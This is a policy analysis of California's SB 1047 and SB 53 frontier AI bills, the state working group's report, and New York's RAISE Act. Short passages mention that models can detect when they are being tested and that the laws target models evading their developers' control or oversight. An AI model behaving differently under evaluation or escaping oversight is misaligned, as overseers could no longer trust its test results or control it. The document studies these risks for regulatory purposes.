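In the letter, Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state sues a company over an inadequate safety plan before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a regulator might enforce the wrong ones. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities.

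In its letter, Anthropic proposed that the state require companies to publish a plan and be honest about it, but let them decide what the plan contained. If a poor plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic thought it fair to hold a developer partly responsible because it can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, while the maker of a laptop used by a terrorist has no realistic way to prevent the attack.

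This kind of liability gives companies a reason to use what they know about their own models. It works less well for the worst cases, because a company cannot pay for damage far larger than its assets, and compensation does not undo mass casualties. The release ban and the power to seek an injunction were meant to prevent harm when someone spots the danger in time.

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled bill |
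|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, unimplemented or misrepresented plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions covered every duty |
| Make the quality of the plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
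| Stop requiring precise, reproducible tests before training | Largely met: detailed test records were due before release |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the division | Met, with a copy for the attorney general |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for models and computing | Met |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | Partly met: the bill no longer named deletion, but courts could order any appropriate relief |
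| Remove customer checks for cloud providers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Not met |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan, and exclude contractors | Not met, apart from simpler procedures for contractors |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not met |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It most valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing then stopped a company from making misleading statements about its plan or test results. It still worried about the audits, which might distract from the main safety questions, and about the attorney general's power to seek an injunction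 before any harm occurred.

Neither letter asked the legislature to delete the release ban, but the July proposal would have weakened it considerably by allowing the state to enforce it before a catastrophe only when the danger was imminent.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that SB 1047 had contained "prescriptive technical mandates." That phrase reasonably describes the version Anthropic opposed in July 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's August 2024 letter, which described the required protocols as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies.

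### The final votes

The amendments did not win over the bill's main opponents. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment, weaken the US technological lead and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes in a letter to the Assembly speaker but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". OpenAI also opposed the bill. Microsoft told KQED it had taken no position but would prefer federal legislation.

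According to LAist, Wiener replied that the bill would write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised the White House and foreign governments. This was a strong reply to the complaint about cost, because a company that was already testing its models and following a safety plan would have had fairly little new work. Anthropic, which had such a plan, called the burden feasible. The reply was less convincing for companies worried about liability, because their voluntary promises included neither a release ban that a court could enforce nor penalties tied to the cost of training.

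Wiener also told KQED that he was not interested in passing "a symbolic bill" and would refuse amendments that made it weak. The August text had weaker penalties and a weaker oversight body than the July text, but it kept the ban and the audits, so it still required much more than disclosure.

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records that the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August and that the Senate accepted its changes 30 to 9 the next day. Only one senator had voted against the stricter May version. The Senate vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

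### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) returned the bill on 29 September with a message to the senate. He first objected to its scope, questioning whether the state should regulate models by their cost and the computing power used to train them or by their "actual risks". He argued that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

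He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to adapt as they changed.

The point about small models was partly right. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold. A very dangerous model trained cheaply on biological data could therefore have stayed outside the bill until the legislature acted. The Assembly committee had acknowledged a similar problem in June. But this is a reason to add small models to the bill, and it doesn't justify exempting large ones in the meantime.

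The objection about uses is less convincing. It suits a law about discrimination in hiring or lending, where the harm depends on which decision a company hands over to the system. But someone who wants help with a bioweapon can ask for it in an ordinary chat, and selling a model only for "basic functions" does not remove its ability to help.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and called for proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. The bill he was vetoing required a safety protocol, under that name, as well as safeguards before release and penalties for violations that caused harm. He also praised the work of the US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance developers would have had to consider under the bill.

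In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the text could still be changed. The complaint about inconsistency is partly fair. Newsom could coherently want a law that covered more models and demanded less of each, but his message did not say which of the bill's demands he would have removed.

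### The compute threshold or the release ban

Newsom's veto message does not mention the release ban. It describes the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating a board. Its most specific criticism concerns the threshold, and Foley & Lardner summarised the veto as a concern about which models the bill covered.

That explanation became harder to accept a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and, like SB 1047, applied to large models regardless of use. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) nevertheless described it as "commonsense guardrails" that would let innovation continue. If the compute threshold had been a decisive objection in 2024, it should have been a serious one in 2025 too. Newsom may have changed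 his mind, but SB 53 also required much less of developers, with neither a release ban nor compulsory audits.

The phrase "stringent standards" therefore probably explains the veto better than the discussion of thresholds does. It could include the release ban, but it could equally refer to the audits, the shutdown requirement or the liability for harm. SB 53 left out all of these at once. There is no good evidence that Newsom would have signed SB 1047 if the legislature had removed only the ban.

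Newsom's stated preference for judging a system's "actual risks" slightly supports the ban, because the ban depended more directly than any other provision in the bill on the risk a model posed.

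## What did California's expert group recommend after the veto?

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help the state work out what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), they were to produce an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. In his veto message, Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for lacking such an analysis.

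The three led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In December 2024, they promised a draft early in 2025 and a final report by summer (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2024, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). They released the draft on 18 March 2025 and took public comments until 8 April. They received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and non-profit groups.

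The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, followed on 17 June. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Newsom used the report's release to attack the proposal in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report with the three leaders, offered principles for legislators and took no position on any bill.

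### The evidence dilemma

The working group took its central problem, the "evidence dilemma," from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma arises because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Rules made early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for better evidence may be unprepared when harm arrives, especially if AI's abilities improve suddenly.

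The evidence was much stronger for some risks than for others. Scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations had already done clear harm. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control was growing but still unclear, and experts' predictions of their timing ranged from a few months to decades. SB 1047 mostly addressed the less certain risks.

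Bommasani and colleagues argued that legislators should not wait for these harms to happen, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. They said that simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries also count as evidence. They recommended rules that would produce more evidence by requiring companies to disclose what they know, protecting outside researchers and collecting reports of harm.

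This is a sensible response to the dilemma if the risks are small or distant, because a disclosure rule then imposes a fairly small burden. It is less reassuring if the risks are large and close, because information about a dangerous model prevents harm only if somebody has the power to act on it in time.

The June version added findings about biological and cyber risks that had emerged while the group was writing. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. The group also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so an evaluation might underestimate what they would do in real use.

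### Tobacco, energy and the early internet

The group used tobacco to show what happens when companies know more about a risk than the public does. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. They also lobbied successfully for a one-line warning on packets instead of a stronger one. A 1998 legal settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The group concluded that companies should have to disclose their risk research and that independent reviewers should check it.

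The working group gave a similar example from the energy industry, about climate forecasts. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute described a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group concluded that simulations can give useful warning of a harm nobody has yet observed, and that outsiders need access to those simulations.

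Some commenters thought these comparisons unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The comparisons hold even without bad motives, as long as companies know more than everyone else and have a commercial reason to be selective about what they share.

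The group's internet example was weaker. The group described how a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day in 1988. It claimed that researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses "decades earlier", and that the government had missed its chance to build security into the network. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) called this bad history. It noted that the internet protocol did not exist two decades before the worm, and that the 1976 article the group cited blamed the disorganisation of operating systems. The final report still repeats the claim.

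The critics were right about the dates, but their objection is weaker for the years after 1988, when the worm had made the weaknesses obvious and security gaps persisted as the internet became commercial. They also argued that nobody can anticipate a technology's effects more than three or four years ahead, so early rules will mostly address the wrong problems. That is a good argument against telling developers how to design their models, but a much weaker one against requiring them to publish their test results.

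### Disclosure and verification

The group wanted more public information about how developers get their data, manage risks, protect models from theft and test models before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The average score was 47% for risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and only 15% for the effects of models in use. Companies already had much of this information for their own purposes, so publishing it would be fairly cheap.

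The group called its approach "trust but verify". It distinguished independent researchers from developers' paid contractors, who have a commercial relationship to protect. Many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, and a researcher who found a flaw risked losing access or being sued. The group therefore favoured a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. The group also wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them and whether they could speak freely.

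The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, complained that the draft report did nothing to encourage outside testing before release. The final version partly addresses this by suggesting that states could use federal AI institutions' expertise for standardised evaluations, but it does not propose requiring developers to give outside testers access. The center also warned about "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that change nothing. It wanted companies to disclose enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, because a rating such as "medium" risk is not much use to outsiders. SB 1047 would have required that level of detail in developers' own records.

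The center's other concern was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. A 2024 appeals court decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, had cast doubt on California's transparency rules. The working group added a passage on this to the final report. It wrote that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule that covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not "unduly burdensome", and less likely to uphold one that demands "highly subjective" statements. The group did not apply this test to particular disclosures. A compute figure seems likely to pass, but a company's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable is harder to classify.

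Some information will come out only if employees reveal it. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of conduct, and possibly covering contractors. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) recommends more firmly that the law protect people who disclose risks to public safety even if the company has followed every law and policy.

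### Reporting harm after release

The group also wanted the state to learn from accidents, as regulators do in aviation and medicine. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, and two federal health agencies jointly collect reports of possible side effects after vaccination. A similar reporting system for AI could reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

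Under the group's proposal, developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of reportable events would start narrow, because too many minor reports can hide the serious ones. The agency in charge would revise the list as reports came in. It would also pass reports to agencies with relevant authority, which might be able to act under existing law.

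Reading and investigating reports is harder than collecting them, and the group cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting system would cost billions of dollars over ten years. Compliance can be poor even when reporting is mandatory. Confidentiality and some immunity from punishment help with this in aviation, but they also make it harder to hold a company responsible for what it reports.

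One suggestion was that a developer could be excused from mandatory incident reporting if it tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This resembles SB 1047's abandoned exemption, but would depend on doing the tests rather than passing them. It seems a poor trade, because the main reason to collect incident reports is that testing before release misses some problems.

### Why compute is a poor measure of risk

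The working group considered four ways to decide which developers a law should cover: the size of the company, the cost of training, the model's test results and the model's effect on the world. For each, the group asked when it can be known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

Compute does well on these practical questions but is a poor measure of danger. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates any count of the compute used to create the smaller model. Training compute also stays the same however many people use the model. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that legislators should not use compute alone and that, if they used it at all, it would probably work best as a first filter.

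They were more sceptical of thresholds based on a company's size. Such a threshold might miss a small company like DeepSeek, which had built an influential model, and catch a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Legislators did not follow this advice closely, since SB 53 included a revenue threshold for its heavier duties.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defended compute as a first filter because the models that use the most of it are still the most likely to develop unexpected abilities. They wanted to combine it with capability tests and a way to update the definitions. They said SB 1047 allowed no updates except for inflation, but the bill also let the Government Operations Agency revise the compute figures. The working group agreed that updates should be possible, and recommended that legislators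 allow changes to both the measure and the threshold.

Test results reflect the actual risk more directly. The group called thresholds based on them "promising" but saw practical problems. Results come too late to trigger duties that apply during training, and there was no agreement on which evaluations to trust. The group hoped that government testing institutes, companies' own safety frameworks and outside audits would eventually lead to agreement.

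### What was ready in 2025

Legislators could have acted on several recommendations without waiting for better science, by requiring companies to publish their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers and giving researchers a safe harbour. In its response to the draft, Anthropic pointed out that no frontier company was then required to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice". It supported a light-touch rule on this, much as it had in its letter on SB 1047 the previous July. Incident reporting needed more preparation, but an existing agency could run it.

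Compulsory audits were further off because there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. That July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed annual audits starting in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes private governance of AI, proposed that the state authorise new bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would have had a defence against negligence claims. Arnold and colleagues considered it risky to limit liability this way while nobody knew how large the dangers were or which precautions worked. The safe harbour in the final report is for researchers, not for AI companies.

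The draft disappointed people who wanted a stronger law. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told CalMatters that it mainly advised the state to wait and see. His criticism was fair on capability thresholds, but the group was plainly ready for the state to require disclosure. Wiener praised the draft and said his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53.

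Critics on the other side doubted that California needed new rules for models at all. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* compared summarising a restaurant menu with summarising a patient's symptoms, the same technical task with very different risks. The alliance, which promotes open-source AI, thought each company should deal with the risks it was best placed to control. The working group expanded its discussion of open models in response to comments, but treated rules for particular uses as outside its remit. The alliance's argument works well for medical software, but for bioweapons it has the same weakness as Newsom's similar objection to SB 1047.

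### Conditions on release

Bommasani and colleagues neither recommended nor rejected conditions on release. They mentioned SB 1047's cost threshold and its attempt to make safety practices more transparent, but not its ban on unreasonably risky releases. "Red lines", or limits that a developer must not cross, appear only in a summary of public comments, with no reply from the group.

The group postponed using test results to decide which developers a law should cover. Doubts about the tests matter more for a rule that makes a model's release depend on its results, because a mistaken result could block a safe model or let a dangerous one through, rather than give a company too many or too few duties. The group did not make this argument, but it follows fairly naturally from what it wrote about evaluations.

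The report also did not object to product limits in general. It counted pesticide regulation, in which agencies evaluate toxicity studies, as a success, and it cited the federal limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of children's products. Laboratories have an established method for measuring lead in a toy, but tests of AI capabilities were still immature.

The group expected disclosure to help governments decide whether they needed to do more to reduce risks to an acceptable level, so it left room for stricter rules later. Its doubts about testing were a serious objection to any law with a fixed pass mark, but a less direct one to SB 1047's release ban, which did not depend on a test score.

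## What must developers publish under SB 53, and what was cut from the bill?

Three weeks after the working group's final report, Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to include many of the report's disclosure proposals. The resulting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on each model they release. Neither the law nor any earlier draft of the bill contained a release ban.

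### Which companies the law covers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law therefore applies to a company before its model is finished. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a big technology group counts as large.

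Only revenue counts, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars in investment and trained a frontier model, but had sold little, would have only the lighter duties. The working group had warned that size thresholds could miss companies like this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

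### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
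- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

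This definition leaves out a fairly likely kind of harm. If criminals use a model to write malicious code but direct the attack themselves, the model is under human oversight, so the second item does not seem to apply even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered one that assisted in an attack. The July draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which could have included hundreds of smaller thefts that together exceeded $1 billion.

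### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
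- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft and tampering;
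- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law requires a company to explain how it sets its thresholds, but the law does not set any. One company could set its biological threshold at a model that gives a novice useful help, and another could set it at a model that guides a novice through the whole process without other help. The second company's models would have to be much more dangerous before they reached its threshold, yet both companies' frameworks would comply.

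The law also does not require a company to use outside testers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the September bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that used no outside testers could comply by disclosing that it used none.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, which makes the company's promises legally binding but also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule that a third party must be able to tell whether a developer is following its plan.

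A company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No agency approves the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so the main check is public criticism.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers information that most companies would put on a product page anyway. The text from AGORA lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

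A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in a system card or model card, which companies already tend to publish with a new model.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company can use a new model internally for months without publishing a report on it. For internal use, a large developer must instead send summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives incident reports. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

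### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not provide for the attorney general to request the full text, which will make it harder for the state to check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or just hides embarrassing information.

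The law also bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt only if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly announced that a model had passed its tests would not be protected.

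### Whistleblowers

The new whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not punish such an employee for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The rules cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report.

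If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

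Most engineers at an AI company are not covered employees. Contractors are not covered either, and the Assembly committee pointed out that this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected. But California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, and a large developer that breaks its framework now violates the law. For large developers, this largely closes the gap in protection that the working group had identified. Engineers outside the safety staff still have much weaker protection when they report dangers the framework does not address.

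### Penalties

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. That fine will not deter a company that expects to earn much more by releasing a model early. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might deter it, particularly if customers or investors care about the company's reputation.

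The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report, or lied about its model's risks, would break the law but would not face a fine under this clause. This makes the lighter tier of duties close to voluntary, apart from the whistleblower rules, which employees can enforce in court.

### How the bill grew in July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a statement of intent to legislate on frontier models. By the spring it contained two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The amendments of 8 July added the publication duties.

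On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments that strengthened the bill, and Wiener had already agreed to them. The committee observed that Google and OpenAI had both reported how close recent models came to the company's own danger thresholds, while the bill's disclosure requirements mainly covered testing procedures. Under the amendments, a developer had to publish its thresholds, how it would assess whether a model had reached one, and what it would do if so. Its report on each model had to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold and what the developer had done in response.

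The 8 July text already required a developer to publish its reasons for deploying a model if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk. This was the closest SB 53 came to a condition on release. A company could still have released the model, but only by publicly admitting that it was taking a catastrophic risk, which few would want to do. The rule also gave companies an incentive to conclude that the risk fell just short of catastrophic, because then they would not have to explain the deployment. The committee's amendment appears to have removed that incentive by requiring reasons for every deployment.

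The amendments would also have required yearly audits from 2030. An independent auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety plan, and identified any parts of the plan too unclear to judge compliance. The developer would have kept the full report, and the attorney general would have received a high-level summary.

These audits would have been narrower than those in SB 1047 because they would have tested a company only against its own plan. The check for unclear passages was probably the most useful part, since it would have exposed the vague promises that the enacted law gives companies a reason to make.

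The same amendments lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently used that revenue figure in its proposal for a transparency law.

### What the September amendments removed

The audits were cut first, in the version before the 5 September text, and most of the other cuts came in the 5 September text. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September listed 13 ways in which the bill had been narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns", but did not attribute particular changes to particular opponents. The best evidence of which opponents wanted which changes is a July letter from a coalition of the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

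| Subject | July committee version | Enacted law | The coalition's request in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
| Safety plan | Described "in specific detail" | The developer's approach to ten subjects | Less detail |
| Report on each model | Results, thresholds reached and reasons for deployment | Summaries of assessments, results and other steps | A high-level summary in an existing model card |
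| Outside testers | Their access, their independence and limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement | Their involvement, if any |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state | Broader confidentiality in general |
| False statements | No exception | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith | A ban on intentional, or at least reckless, statements only |
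| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general could make them | Legislature makes them, with yearly advice | Limits on the attorney general's power |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | A focus on the model's risk instead of the developer's size |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | At least 60 days to correct a violation, and a focus on material failures |
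| Whistleblowing contractors | Protected | Not protected | No contractors in the definition of "employee" |

The coalition got many of the changes it wanted to the definitions and disclosures. It complained that the July bill used three overlapping terms for danger, and the September text merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk". It suggested excluding public data, federal operations and non-material contributions to harm, and the law excludes all three. It also objected that existing software could "assist in a cyberattack", and that phrase is no longer in the text. It failed to get theft by deception excluded.

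Its main argument for less detail was security. It wrote that publishing a company's cyber defences was almost like a bank putting the locations of its cameras online. That is a fair point about cybersecurity, although the July bill already allowed redactions to protect it. But it is a poor reason to hide how long outside testers had with a model or whether they could speak freely, because an attacker cannot do much with that information. The working group had specifically wanted the public to know both.

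Cutting the threshold disclosure matters less than cutting the requirement to give reasons for deployment. A large developer must still summarise the results of its assessments, and an honest summary would normally reveal whether a model had reached a threshold. But a company can now publish a worrying result without explaining why it released the model.

The bill's supporters may not have noticed that change. The sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a letter, the Secure AI Project and its allies had praised the rule on reasons for deployment, citing it by section number, as a way to show how developers justify their safety decisions. The Senate floor analysis of 12 September reprinted this praise, but by then the cited paragraph was about model cards.

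No known request explains why legislators cut the audits from the bill. The coalition's letter did not mention them, but it was written on 12 July, before the committee published the audit proposal, so the omission does not mean that the coalition accepted them. Opponents may have objected later, or legislators may have expected Newsom to object because he had vetoed a bill with compulsory audits the year before, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

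The legislature dropped contractors from the September text, going further than the coalition had asked. The coalition did not want to call contractors "employees", because this could confuse their legal status elsewhere, but it suggested a new term that would cover both groups. Anthropic had asked for the same exclusion of contractors in SB 1047.

The enacted law also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the July version reserved the $10 million maximum for repeated violations that were knowing and created a serious danger. The cap was $1 million for a first violation of that kind, and $100,000 if the violation was either knowing or dangerous but not both. A company that unknowingly broke a rule without creating a serious danger faced at most $10,000, and had 30 days to correct a first violation. The enacted law replaced these tiers with a single cap of $1 million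 and no correction period.

The maximum penalty for the worst violations is therefore a tenth of what it was earlier, while the maximum for a harmless mistake is a hundred times higher. In September the coalition complained that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". It was right that the text allows this, but a court has to consider severity, so it is unlikely to impose anything close to that amount for a late document.

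The move to confidential reports on internal use gave the state information that outside experts cannot check. According to the July committee analysis, these reports matter because the most serious risks may appear well before a model reaches the public. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on safety incidents, but it need not publish anything about these reports. The coalition still objected, arguing that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal them.

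A few of the September changes strengthened the bill. The July version required a developer to "implement" its plan, and the September version added an explicit duty to comply with it. The September version also introduced the yearly review and gave some duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July version had exempted entirely.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the list of supporters. In its letter to Wiener, which the Assembly committee printed, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what the company and many competitors already did. It argued that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

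This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. A company that publishes bad test results is at a disadvantage if its rivals can keep theirs secret, and SB 53 removes much of that disadvantage. The bill does less to equalise the cost of safety, because a rival can comply with a much weaker framework. Anthropic also had little to lose from compulsory disclosure, since it already published a framework and system cards.

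OpenAI and Meta were on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents. They may still have taken a position, because companies can also lobby privately or through trade associations.

The Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for the September cuts but remained opposed. They asked him to make clear that a developer was not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers of risky models from its main duties, and cited DeepSeek as an example. The objection has some merit, but the same groups had opposed SB 1047, which applied its full duties to any developer of a covered model, regardless of revenue.

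Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the required planning impractical, especially for start-ups. It devoted part of its July letter to criticizing a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the 8 July text no longer contained.

### The votes

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May, six weeks before Wiener added the disclosure rules, so the vote is little evidence of support for those rules. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10 to 0 in July and 12 to 1 in September, according to the CalMatters record of the bill.

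The Senate floor analysis lists the full Assembly's 12 September vote as 45 to 7, but marks the roll call as unavailable, so the count was provisional. The bill then returned to the Senate, which had to accept the Assembly's amendments before Newsom could sign it.

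## How did New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases become a disclosure law?

When Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act. Its sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept a ban on unreasonably risky releases in the bill. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature replace most of it with SB 53's text.

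### The bill that both houses passed

The June 2025 text from the New York State Senate applied to "large developers", which it defined by their spending on computing power, not their revenue. A large developer had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Computing for an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so training one met both conditions. Developers had to calculate the cost at average US cloud prices, so a company could not stay under the threshold by using cheap chips of its own.

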